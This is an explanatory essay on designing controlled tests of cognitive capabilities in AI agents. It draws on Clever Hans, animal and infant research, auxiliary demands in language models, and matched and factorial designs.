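# Experimental design for testing cognitive capabilities in AI agents

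## What a controlled test of a cognitive capability has to rule out

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions and receives the results, over many steps. Researchers test agents for cognitive capabilities such as planning, counting or keeping track of an object that has gone out of sight, and they usually report the outcome as a score. The score alone is weak evidence about whether an agent has the capability, because the agent can succeed without using it or fail for unrelated reasons. Experimental design here means building the test so that researchers can check and rule out these other explanations. Many of the methods come from psychologists who study animals and infants, since neither can say how they solved a problem.

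### Clever Hans

The standard cautionary case is Hans, a horse that a former mathematics teacher named von Osten showed to visitors in Berlin in 1904. Hans answered most questions by tapping a forefoot. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), a psychologist's account of the experiments that settled what the horse could do, records his apparent abilities. Asked to add two fifths and one half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He gave the factors of 28, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, worked out calendar dates and identified which note to remove to make a chord pleasant. Experienced educators placed him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

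Many people suspected fraud. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to look for it. Each watched a different part of von Osten's body, such as the eyes or the right hand, and none saw a signal. His horse, Hans, had also answered other people correctly while von Osten was away, which was hard to explain by a secret code. In its report, the group ruled out deliberate tricks and any unintentional sign of a familiar kind, and called for further investigation. It did not claim that Hans could think, though many people read the report that way. The group had mostly looked for signals rather than trying to block them. In five trials it did keep a number from von Osten, who then asked Hans to calculate with it. Hans nearly always tapped the number itself instead of the answer, which the members could attribute to a misunderstanding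 over the instructions.

That autumn Pfungst, working with Stumpf, blocked possible cues from the questioner by showing Hans number cards that nobody else present could see. Hans tapped the correct number in 8% of the 49 trials in which the questioner did not know it, compared with 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner did. The two kinds of trial alternated, so fatigue or a bad mood could not explain the difference.

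The other manipulation used large blinders. Hans answered 6% of questions correctly in the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% in the 56 trials where he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so his failures can't be explained by the blinders upsetting him. Earlier trials had used smaller blinders, and in 39 of those 108 trials it was unclear whether Hans could see the questioner. He answered 72% of the 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight and concluded that the horse needed no visual sign.

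Hans was responding to movements of the questioner's head. After posing a problem, the questioner bent slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst learned to make the movements on purpose and could then get any answer he liked without asking a question. Stumpf reported the explanation on 9 December 1904. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many animal studies still passed peer review without proper controls for this kind of cueing.

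### Two ways for a test to go wrong

The case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, illustrates most of the terms a test designer needs. Arithmetic was the *target skill*, the one cognitive capability the test was meant to measure. The visible presence of someone who knew the answer was a *confound*, a factor that varied along with the skill Hans seemed to show, so nobody could credit his success to that skill alone. A *control condition* is a version of the task that changes or removes one factor to test a rival explanation, as the hidden cards and the blinders did. Reading the questioner's head was a *shortcut*, a way to succeed without the target skill. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the capability its designers say it measures. The courtyard exhibition had almost none as a test of arithmetic, because Hans could succeed by using the shortcut.

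These terms rest on the distinction between performance and competence. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They deliberately avoid the term "knowledge" so that the definitions can apply to a machine without assuming that it has a mind like ours. Performance can exceed competence, as when a student cheats, or fall short of it, as when a well-prepared student panics. A test can therefore credit a system with a skill it lacks (a false positive) or miss one it has (a false negative).

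Language models have provided good examples of the false positive. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test of everyday knowledge, uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small", and the subject has to say what is too small. By 2020 models scored above 90%. *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2024) describes what happened when Elazar and colleagues cut the trophy and the suitcase out of the sentence, or removed its whole first half. Nothing that remained could justify a preference for either answer, yet models still chose correctly more often than chance. Some of the 90% therefore came from associations between words, though not necessarily all of it. Blinders remove only the cue, whereas this control keeps the cue and removes what the skill requires. Pfungst had come across the same check by accident when he found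 that Hans answered just as well if nobody asked the question.

False negatives get less attention than false positives in AI research, and Millière and Rathkopf consider this imbalance a bias. Their main concern is the *auxiliary demand*, a task requirement unrelated to the target skill that can make a capable subject fail. To test whether language models track grammar, Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English and also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. Models often did better on the second test. Stating a judgment about grammar is a separate ability, and models that lacked it looked worse at grammar than they were. Developmental psychologists have long had a similar argument about when infants understand that hidden objects still exist.

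It can be hard to tell which error has occurred. Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, based on a NeurIPS 2025 keynote, describes her study with Martha Lewis of letter puzzles such as this one: if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? GPT models did well with the ordinary alphabet but substantially worse with a shuffled one, while people did about equally well with both. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as a sign that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues, who had reported the models' original success, replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models did badly without a tool, so the drop reflected their trouble with counting. Because both explanations fit the scores, an obvious next control is to do the counting for the models and see whether they then solve the puzzles.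 A designer who expects the objection can include this control from the start.

A stricter standard of proof produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so no threshold eliminates both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* points out that the right balance depends partly on the consequences of each error. Better controls are the way to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

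### Why agents are harder to test than question-answerers

Most of the examples so far involve a question and one answer, but a test of an agent has more parts. The *environment* is the simulated or software world in which the agent acts, such as a maze with walls, rewards and rules of movement. If the agent runs on a language model, there is usually also a *harness*, the software around the model that feeds it observations, stores its memory, gives it access to tools and carries out its actions. For example, the model outputs "turn left", the harness turns that into a movement, and the environment returns a new view.

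Each exchange between tester and subject can leak information about the answer. The horse Clever Hans received his cue while he was tapping, not when he was asked the question. Because he answered with a series of taps, a single signal to stop was enough to produce any correct number. If he had had to pick a written number in one movement, a signal to stop would not have helped, and the questioner would have had to reveal where the answer was. An AI agent's environment also responds after every action, and any response that differs between the right path and the wrong one can steer an agent that doesn't understand the problem. Allowing repeated attempts also helps an agent that is only guessing. With four doors to choose from, it finds the food a quarter of the time on a single try, and every time if it can keep opening doors.

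Long tasks also produce false negatives. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. It will complete a 50-step task only about 36% of the time (0.98^50), even if it understood the task perfectly at the start. The steps may also depend on *baseline competences*, abilities that the task requires but is not meant to measure, such as seeing the objects or steering towards a goal. The harness may also lose an observation that the agent needed, or supply a tool that does the hard part for it.

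One advantage of many steps is that they leave a long record. When doubters suggested that the questioner's head moved after Hans had stopped tapping, Pfungst and his colleagues had one observer time the horse with a stopwatch and another time the questioner. The head movement came first in most of the measurements, though von Osten's movements were so slight that the observers needed practice to time them. A log of an agent's actions allows the same sort of check with far less effort.

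### Morgan's Canon and the bias towards simple explanations

One might conclude from Hans that the mundane explanation is usually the true one. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a similar rule in 1894. Morgan's Canon says that nobody should attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it.

Voudouris, who works on tests of AI systems, uses a nineteenth-century report of a cat opening a door to illustrate the problem. The cat hung from the handle, pressed the latch with a paw and pushed the door open. It may have understood the mechanism, copied people, or hit on the sequence by trial and error. A cat that understands latches should cope with a slightly different door, but one that learned by trial and error would probably fail. Morgan's Canon, followed strictly, favours trial and error until the cat has been tested on such a door.

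Critics object that the rule can mislead, and Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". One difficulty is that "lower" has no single meaning, because an explanation can be simpler by one measure and more complex by another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an explanation that grants chimpanzees human-like causal learning. It posits an extra mental process but may require fewer evolutionary changes, because humans and chimpanzees are so closely related. Another difficulty is that a determined sceptic can devise an explanation from learned associations for almost any result after the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in research on whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know, defenders of that idea complained that the rival account needed a new behavioural rule for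 every new experiment. An explanation that grows this way is hardly simple, and a standing preference for it would keep producing false negatives.

Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, observes that the canon still has significant influence on the field despite the critiques, while Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, reject the common view that Morgan's own argument for it was fatally flawed. A narrower version seems defensible whichever side is right. If there is independent evidence that a subject has some simple capacity, a test should rule out that capacity as the explanation before anyone credits the subject with more. Language models demonstrably exploit word associations, so a designer has good reason to control for them early, but not to assume that they explain a result when nobody has run that control.

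### Principles proposed for AI

Several researchers have turned this experience into advice for testing AI. *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (Rane et al., 2025) offers five principles: design controls with an adversarial attitude, vary the stimuli, study the kinds of failure, keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about mechanism, and "meet the organism where it is", which means not handicapping the subject with demands it cannot meet. Mitchell's six principles largely overlap with these and add a warning about researchers' tendency to see human qualities in machines. Ivanova gives 14 do's and don'ts.

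All three lists recommend controls for specific alternative strategies, new variations on the test items, and caution in assuming that a machine that matches human scores works as humans do. They also agree that a failure needs interpretation, though Ivanova approaches this mainly through fair comparison, such as giving the model instructions if people get them. Her list is the most specific to AI. It starts with what may have been in the model's training data, and warns against using familiar test items, using machine-written items without checking them, and having one language model grade another without human checks. All three lists focus mainly on language models, and none includes an item on the harness.

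Rane and colleagues applied their principles to transitive inference, the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". They tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the scores are dated, but the design is still useful. The model scored 97% when the items were animals listed in their true order of size, but it could have answered from general knowledge. It scored 92% when random strings of characters replaced the animals, so its success did not depend mainly on general knowledge. Its score fell to 78% when the animals were in reverse order and the premises contradicted the facts. The experimenters then dropped words like "bigger" and taught the order through right-or-wrong feedback on neighbouring pairs, as is done with pigeons. On new pairs the model scored 40%, roughly chance.

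They concluded that GPT-4o lacked a general capacity for transitive inference, but the last result supports this less strongly than it appears to. The feedback version also required the model to work out from 60 separate trials that there was an order to infer, and a subject could fail at that while reasoning perfectly well from stated premises. By their own fifth principle, having to discover the order is a possible auxiliary demand and needs its own control.

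### Do methods from animal research carry over?

Some researchers doubt that it makes sense to borrow methods from animal research to test language models. They argue that these models use so much data and computing power, and depend so heavily on language, that comparing them with any living creature teaches little. Rane and colleagues describe this objection and reply that animal researchers already study extremely varied forms of intelligence and have found methods that work across them. They acknowledge that the results may be less interesting than they hope.

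The reply is fair but incomplete. Animals, however varied, share an evolutionary history, and researchers rely on it when they judge which explanations are plausible. They favour associative learning partly because it occurs in nearly all vertebrates. Researchers have no such background for a language model, and its training data may include the paper that describes the experiment. Millière and Rathkopf make a parallel point about tests designed for people, which rely on assumptions about how humans normally operate that may not hold for a machine. They still want behavioural experiments, alongside studies of the mechanisms inside the model, and they warn against treating an unfamiliar mechanism as a fake one. For example, a model can add if it has a general procedure for addition, even one that no human uses, but not if it only looks up sums in a huge memorised table.

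So the objection counts against importing an animal test complete with its list of rival explanations, but much less against the procedure of naming a rival explanation, working out what it predicts and changing the one factor that would expose it. Pfungst could hide a card from the questioner without knowing how a horse's mind works. Researchers can borrow more from animal tests when agents see and move, since these agents can face tasks close to the originals. Animal-AI, a simulated laboratory that Voudouris and colleagues use, gives agents language-free problems from research on animals and pre-verbal children.

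## Baseline competences that every subject must share

An agent that can't see food or doesn't want it will fail a test of remembering where the food went, however good its memory is. Researchers therefore test such baseline competences before the main test.

### Pretests

For example, in one test of self-control in birds, an experimenter places a mealworm inside a transparent tube open at both ends. A bird usually pecks straight at the worm and hits the plastic. To get the worm, it has to suppress that impulse, an ability psychologists call inhibitory control, and walk round to an open end. Van Horik, Beardsworth and colleagues gave this test to pheasant chicks in *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks* (2019).

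A chick might do badly for reasons unrelated to self-control, such as fear of the apparatus, lack of hunger, or not knowing that it can reach the worm from the end. The experimenters checked for each of these. They spent the chicks' first five days getting them used to entering the test chamber alone. On every trial they left a free worm next to the tube and timed how long the chick took to eat it, since a slow chick was probably frightened or poorly motivated. They also gave each chick five trials with an opaque but otherwise identical tube before the transparent one. The opaque tube hid the worm, so there was little impulse to suppress, but the chick still had to find the open end and get the worm out. If a chick managed the opaque tube and then kept pecking at the transparent one, its trouble had something to do with the transparency.

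Some experimenters also fix a pass mark in advance so they don't have to judge case by case which subjects are ready. In *Repeatability and heritability of inhibitory control performance in wild toutouwai (Petroica longipes)*, a study of New Zealand robins, a bird moved on from the first stage once it had taken the reward within two minutes on three trials in a row.

The same steps work for an AI agent. The designer lists every ability the task needs besides the target skill and writes a pretest for each one. Agents that fail get training or practice until they pass, and only agents that pass take the main test. Suppose the main test requires the agent to remember which of two walls hides the food. One pretest could put the food in plain view, and another could put it behind a glass wall, so that the agent has to steer round the wall but has nothing to remember. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive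 puzzle games, builds the practice into the test by opening with tutorial levels.

Pretest scores are useful even for agents that pass. If an agent reaches the food behind glass on 80% of trials and the hidden food on 76%, 76% is close to the best it could have done with a perfect memory. Without the pretest, readers would take the same score as evidence of a mediocre memory.

### Excluding the subjects that fail

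Only 62 of the 126 pheasant chicks were included in the analysis, because a chick had to get the worm on every trial of every stage, including the self-control tests themselves. Some of the excluded birds never touched the apparatus, and others pecked at it but failed to get the worm. The researchers excluded the unsuccessful peckers because they could not tell inexperience from poor self-control. That is reasonable for any one bird, but a chick that pecked at the transparent tube until the trial ended may have had the worst self-control of all. Excluding such birds would make pheasants look more capable, and more alike, than they are.

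Exclusion can distort results for AI models in the same way. Larger models are often better at both the pretest and the target skill, so the models that pass the pretest are probably above average at the target skill. Excluding a model that cannot steer makes sense if researchers want to know whether models can remember hidden objects. It makes less sense if they want to know how often an agent would succeed at a job that needs memory, because the agent's poor steering would affect its user as well. In both cases, researchers should list the excluded model as untested rather than give it a zero, and report how many models dropped out at each stage.

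### When preparation teaches the answer

Researchers can lose fewer subjects by training them for longer, but training can end up teaching the target skill. After the first tube test, the pheasant experimenters gave each chick ten trials with food behind a transparent barrier. For some chicks the barrier always stood on the same side of the chamber, so the same detour always worked. For the others it switched sides from trial to trial. All the chicks then took the tube test again, and those trained with the fixed barrier improved more. They had apparently learned a routine of movement that raised their self-control scores. (After exclusions there were 37 chicks in the fixed-barrier group and 25 in the other, so differences in who dropped out may have contributed.)

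An earlier pheasant study, *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?* (van Horik, Langley and colleagues, 2018), found that experience with a transparent tube or barrier improved later performance. This complicates the design of the pretest. A chick that has never encountered clear plastic can't know that it is solid until it has pecked it at least once, and practice with an opaque tube does not teach this. Knowing that clear plastic is solid is therefore a baseline competence, but a chick that learns this by walking round transparent barriers is also practising the target skill. The problem extends beyond pheasants. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review covering 182 tasks, gives confounding factors for every common type.

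It helps to vary the preparation, as the switching barrier did, so that there is no single routine to learn. The pheasant experimenters also removed the barrier for one trial, because a bird that still walked round the empty space was probably following a routine. Researchers who test AI can also copy a model, give the copies different amounts of preparation and compare the scores. The controls were probably the obstacle if the score jumps after one demonstration of them, but if it climbs slowly over hundreds of practice trials, the agent may well be learning the task itself.

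### Infants and hidden objects

Preparation is of limited use with a five-month-old, so developmental psychologists have usually tried to remove the auxiliary demands instead. Their longest argument about this concerns object permanence, the understanding that an object continues to exist when out of sight. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts that the psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy under a cloth, and he concluded that they lack object permanence. Later psychologists objected that searching also requires the infant to remember the toy and coordinate several movements to get it.

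Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised a test that did not require infants to search for a hidden object. Infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind it. In one event the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box, and in the other, which was physically impossible, it kept going through the space the box occupied. The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event, as if they had expected the box to stop the screen. Novelty alone should have made them look longer at the possible event, because the impossible one repeated the full swing that had already bored them.

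However, infants sometimes prefer what is familiar, and an infant might look longer at the full swing because they have not yet tired of it. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, familiarised 36 infants with different versions of the event and concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity determined how long they looked. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, looking time rose by similar amounts whether infants saw a merely new object or one that had impossibly turned into another. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured infants' pupil size instead and found evidence of object permanence only in the 18-month-olds. In 2024, the introduction to *Violations of physical and psychological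 expectations in the human adult brain* still described the processes behind infants' longer looking as "hotly debated".

Piaget's task probably underestimates infants, but the looking task may overestimate them, because removing the need to search also introduced a possible shortcut. Infants also seem to fail search tasks for reasons other than clumsiness. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* reports that nine-month-olds will retrieve an object from one hiding place, but often return to that place after the experimenter hides the object in a second one. These infants have in effect passed a pretest for searching, so poor coordination cannot explain their mistake, though a weak memory or trouble suppressing a habit could.

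### Knowledge that designers assume

Tests also depend on knowledge that nobody checks, because designers assume that every subject has it. In AI the best-known list of such knowledge is the Core Knowledge priors, which come from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, one of the three researchers behind the drawbridge study, and her collaborators. The list includes the following:

- **Objects:** they persist over time, move along continuous paths and affect each other on contact.
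- **Number:** small quantities, and comparisons such as larger and smallest.
- **Space:** lines, simple shapes, symmetry and containment.
- **Agency:** other beings have minds and act on their goals.

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles, to draw on priors of this kind so that humans and machines could compete on equal terms.

Spelke's hypothesis is that these notions are innate. A commentary on *An Evaluation of Universal Grammar and the Phonological Mind* states this as the claim that knowledge rests on inborn, domain-specific principles, which therefore appear early and in everyone. *Is Empiricism Innate?* sets out the arguments on both sides. Supporters of innateness point to abilities in very young infants and in people who had no opportunity to learn them, and argue that experience provides too little information to explain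 what people come to know. Opponents reply that powerful learning mechanisms could produce this knowledge, sometimes soon after birth. *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision* describes evidence that people can develop intuitions about geometry without sight or formal education. This counts against seeing or school as the source of these intuitions, but blind people can still learn about shapes by touch and movement.

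A designer who tests only human adults can ignore this dispute, because adults have these notions wherever they came from. An AI model has neither human genes nor a human childhood, so the designer needs to check whether it has these notions. Even a model that has them may be unable to use them in the format of the test. AI systems that do well on ARC have usually received the grids as rows of digits that stand for colours, and must find the shapes in those rows before they can apply a notion of objects. When models received images instead, on a simpler version of ARC called ConceptARC, they sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the dimensions of the grid. A designer could check for such problems by first asking the model how many objects a grid contains, or which shape is inside which.

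### Auxiliary demands in language models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the argument about infants to AI. Auxiliary demands impair younger children's performance more than older children's, so Hu and Frank predicted a larger effect on weaker models than on stronger ones. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none trained to follow instructions. In the grammar test, the undemanding method compared the probabilities the model assigned to two sentences, while the demanding method asked the model for the number of the better sentence.

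The gap between the two methods on grammar tended to shrink as models grew, as did the gaps on predicting the last word of a passage and on number puzzles in which models either compared a set of possible answers or had to produce one. But in two model families the grammar gap hardly changed with size, because models of every size were close to guessing when they had to reply with a number. The prediction that the gap would shrink also lacked statistically significant support on trick questions. One such question asks the price of a coat if a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The answer is $1.50, but larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answers to questions like this, even when responding was made easier.

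Models that follow instructions are now standard and are unlikely to have trouble replying with a 1 or a 2. Other auxiliary factors have become more important. Millière and Rathkopf note that a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can fail a problem when limited to a few steps but solve it when allowed more. A designer can check for this by running the test with several step limits. Millière and Rathkopf also describe a factor that is harder to detect from outside the model. Small networks trained on a type of addition had formed a general procedure for it, but answers they had memorised earlier still interfered with their performance.

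Researchers who test agents can rarely use Hu and Frank's undemanding method, because companies often don't disclose their models' probabilities. The method also shares a weakness with the drawbridge test. A model that assigns the right probabilities but can't pick out the grammatical sentence when asked is rather like an infant who looks longer but doesn't search. The model has some information about grammar, but a test of what an agent can do should probably not credit it with a skill it can't use.

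### Fair comparison between humans and machines

Comparing two kinds of subject makes this harder, because a task that is trivial for one may place a serious auxiliary demand on the other. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, calls for "species-fair" comparisons and suggests three ways to achieve them.

One way to compare humans and machines more fairly is to give the machines human limitations. Changes to a photograph too small for people to see can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. This seems to show that human and machine vision differ deeply. But when Elsayed and colleagues made classifiers view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes that still fooled the classifiers also made the cat look doglike to people.

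Researchers can also test people under the same limitations as machines. Some classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the same kind of list, and they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.

A fair comparison between people and machines sometimes requires different materials for each. When people try to recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, their accuracy drops sharply once the piece is smaller than a certain size. Machines' accuracy had seemed to decline gradually, but the pieces used to test them came from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues selected pieces that suited the machines, the machines' accuracy dropped sharply too.

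A fair test can also confirm that a difference between subjects is real. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of speech, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, but he still failed to learn its grammar. Kim and colleagues found that nine image-recognition networks could learn to judge whether two shapes touched, but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone could find no unfair constraint that would explain this failure.

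The clearest example of unequal preparation comes from tests on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the shelves holds are old", in which the verb "are" must agree with the distant noun "keys". Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled such sentences better than language models did. As Millière and Rathkopf report, Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

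A few examples seem unlikely to have taught the models the target skill, and the people were trained too. A stricter experiment would use only simple sentences as examples and then test nested ones, so that the examples explained the task without showing the nested structure.

Hu (2026), in *AI Model Evaluation*, reports that researchers still disagree about whether to test humans and models under identical conditions or tailor the conditions to each. Hu and Lampinen are among those who favor tailoring. The case for tailored conditions seems stronger when testing competence, because identical instructions do not guarantee that both subjects understand the task. The conditions should ensure that humans and models alike know what counts as an answer and how to give it. Reporting scores with and without preparation would let readers see how much the choice of conditions affects the results.

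### Two designs from 2026

Two recent projects claim to have removed the auxiliary demands from tests of AI agents. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ChildAgentEval, ten browser tasks modelled on a standard intelligence test for children and designed mainly to see whether agents can imitate the abilities of a child of a given age. The agent has to read web pages, click and type, none of which was part of the original test. To help, the researchers give it a screenshot and a list of the buttons and other elements on the page. They say its failures therefore reflect "genuine reasoning deficits" and not misplaced clicks.

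The list deals with misplaced clicks, but the researchers describe no separate pretest for the rest of the interface, and some of the scores look odd. In Block Design, a task about arranging blocks into a pattern, all six models scored between 0 and 0.15 out of 1 in every condition. They may all be bad at spatial reasoning, or all have struggled with the page. More strangely, when its prompt simply stated an age, Qwen3.5-27B scored at least 0.95 at explaining what two things have in common and no more than 0.09 on vocabulary. It is hard to see how a model could do the first without knowing what the words mean.

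The scoring rules may be one cause. Early vocabulary items require an exact keyword, and a task ends after a set number of consecutive zeros. A model that knew the words but phrased its first answers differently could be stopped before it reached the later items. Instructions to act like a child may also lower scores, although this model did no better at vocabulary when told to act as a 16-year-old. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that internet delays in reaching a model affect its results on the timed tasks, but they still convert all the scores using norms from children, who did not have to operate a browser. A simple check would be to tell the agent in words how to arrange the blocks and see whether it can enter that answer.

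The other project tests agents in video games. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhyAgentOS*, argue that a game carries out every command faithfully, so any failure must lie in the agent's cognition and not in its control of movement. In their own Minecraft agent, however, one model plans, another interprets the screen, and a trained controller called STEVE-1 turns the plan into key presses and mouse movements. STEVE-1 may choose the wrong ones, so a failure can still lie in the control of movement.

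Comparisons between planners are safer, provided that they all use the same controller. The PhyAgentOS agent completed 99% of the tasks in the wood category, compared with 47% when GPT-4o planned for STEVE-1. The controller can evidently complete those tasks when it gets good directions, so its limits do not explain most of GPT-4o's failures. In the gold category, the PhyAgentOS agent completed only 6% of the tasks, so the controller's limits could explain most of the failures there.

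The argument works better for the survival game *Don't Starve*, where the agent used a text-only interface. Darkness killed it in eight of ten episodes, compared with nine of ten for the same language model without PhyAgentOS. Poor motor control probably didn't cause those deaths, but the agent may not have known that darkness kills, may have misread the description of the scene, or may have failed to plan ahead. The experimenters could warn it that night is about to fall, give it the materials for a torch and see whether it makes one. In Minecraft, they could give STEVE-1 a correct plan written by a person and count how often it gets the gold. If it rarely does, the 6% is weak evidence of how well the agent plans.

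## Isolating the target skill

An agent that passes its pretests can handle the ordinary parts of a task, but its score on the main test still depends on both those parts and the target skill. To separate the two, designers usually run two versions of the task that differ only in whether the agent needs the skill.

### Matched conditions

Suppose a reward rolls behind one of two screens and the agent has to fetch it. In one condition the screens are opaque, so the agent must keep track of an object it can't see, as in Animal-AI's tests of object permanence. In the other they are transparent, and nothing else changes. Two agents get these scores:

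| | Transparent screens | Opaque screens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 57% |

A has the higher score with opaque screens, but it also loses a third of its successes when the reward goes out of sight, while B loses hardly any. Turning this into an estimate of the skill takes four assumptions:

- **Perfect choice in the easy condition.** With transparent screens the agent always heads for the right one. Every failure there is then a failure of steering, so A steers successfully on 90% of trials and B on 60%.
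- **Equal steering.** Opaque screens don't make steering any less reliable, and an agent steers equally well whether or not it has chosen correctly.
- **One choice per trial.** The trial ends if the agent goes behind the wrong screen.
- **Knowing or guessing.** The agent either knows where the reward is or guesses, and a guess is right half the time.

Under the first three assumptions, the score with opaque screens equals the rate of successful steering multiplied by the rate of correct choices. Dividing the score by the steering rate shows that A chose correctly on 67% of opaque trials (60/90) and B on 95% (57/60).

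Some of those choices were lucky guesses. If the agent knows the location on a proportion k of trials and guesses on the rest, its rate of correct choices is c = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2c − 1. This gives k = 33% for A and 90% for B. A has the higher raw score but knows where the reward is little more than a third as often as B.

This result depends heavily on the agents steering as well with opaque screens as without them. An opaque screen also hides the ground behind it, which might make an agent more likely to get stuck. If A's steering drops from 90% to 75% with opaque screens, its rate of correct choices is 80% and it knows the location on 60% of trials. If its steering drops to about 63%, A knows the location as often as B was estimated to, and the difference between the two agents comes entirely from steering. B's estimate can change much less in this way, because B succeeded on 57%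 of trials and so must have steered successfully on at least 57%.

The assumption of perfect choice matters less here. If B picks the wrong transparent screen on 20% of trials, its steering must be 75% reliable, and the estimate of its knowledge falls from 90% to 52%. B would have to pick wrongly on 30% of trials for the estimate to fall to A's level. The 50% guessing rate holds even for an agent that always goes left, as long as the reward is behind each screen equally often. But the model doesn't fit an agent with a vague memory that makes it right 70% of the time. Under the formula, it would count as knowing on 40% of trials and guessing on the others.

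A designer can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. If the reward is tall enough to show above an opaque screen, the agent has nothing to remember but still has to steer around the same obstacle, so the score in that condition is a better divisor. An even simpler method is to log which screen the agent heads for and score that choice separately from whether it retrieves the reward.

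Matched pairs are harder to build for a skill such as understanding other people. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. The target is a simple program that picks the best proposal according to the facts it has. To win, the persuader must reveal some facts and withhold others. In one condition the persuader can read the target's information and preferences, and in the other it has to ask about them.

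o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, won 78% of games when it could read this information, compared with 22% for people. When it had to ask for the information, it did not reliably beat the 10% chance level, while people won 29%. Because the ranking reverses, a general difference in ability or effort can't explain both results.

However, the two conditions differ in more than one respect. A player who has to ask must think of asking, choose the questions and know when to stop, as well as reason about the answers. People asked about everything relevant in about 40% of games, even when they had no need to, whereas none of the language models did so in more than 23%. Perhaps o1-preview could have used the answers but rarely asked for them. A third condition, in which the experimenters tell the model what to ask, would help to show whether the difficulty lies in asking or in reasoning about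 the answers.

### Factorial designs

A factorial design varies two or more factors and tests every combination, which shows whether one factor's effect depends on another. In the two-screen task, a designer could add obstacles that cut agent A's steering from 90% to 60%. If steering and memory work independently, A's score with opaque screens should fall from 60% to 40%, because it still chooses correctly on two thirds of trials. If the score falls to 25% instead, the obstacles have probably interfered with A's memory.

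The example also shows that the method of comparing conditions matters. If A scores 40% with opaque screens on the hard route, the gap between transparent and opaque screens is 30 percentage points on the easy route and 20 on the hard one. Comparing these gaps would suggest that obstacles improve A's memory. Dividing the opaque-screen score by the transparent-screen score gives two thirds on both routes, which suggests that obstacles don't affect A's memory.

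*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) applies a factorial design to the memory software of language-model agents. It crosses three ways of storing information with three ways of retrieving it, for nine versions in total. If scores vary much more with the retrieval method than with the storage method, retrieval is the likelier bottleneck. The study compares storage methods as a whole and does not separately measure what information each one loses.

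### Graded difficulty and bsuite

Testing an agent at several levels of a demand shows how much of it the agent can cope with, whereas comparing two conditions can show only that the demand matters. This was a central idea of bsuite, an early collection of isolated tests from DeepMind for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) observed in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* that other benchmarks were becoming more complex, and set out instead to "remove all confounds" from the capabilities of interest. They wanted each experiment to target one issue, leave out distracting factors, challenge the agent, increase smoothly in difficulty and run in under 30 minutes on an ordinary processor.

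The suite includes basic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, to check general competence. It then repeats them with noisy rewards, and with rewards multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100, to test whether an agent that can learn the original task can still learn it under those changes.

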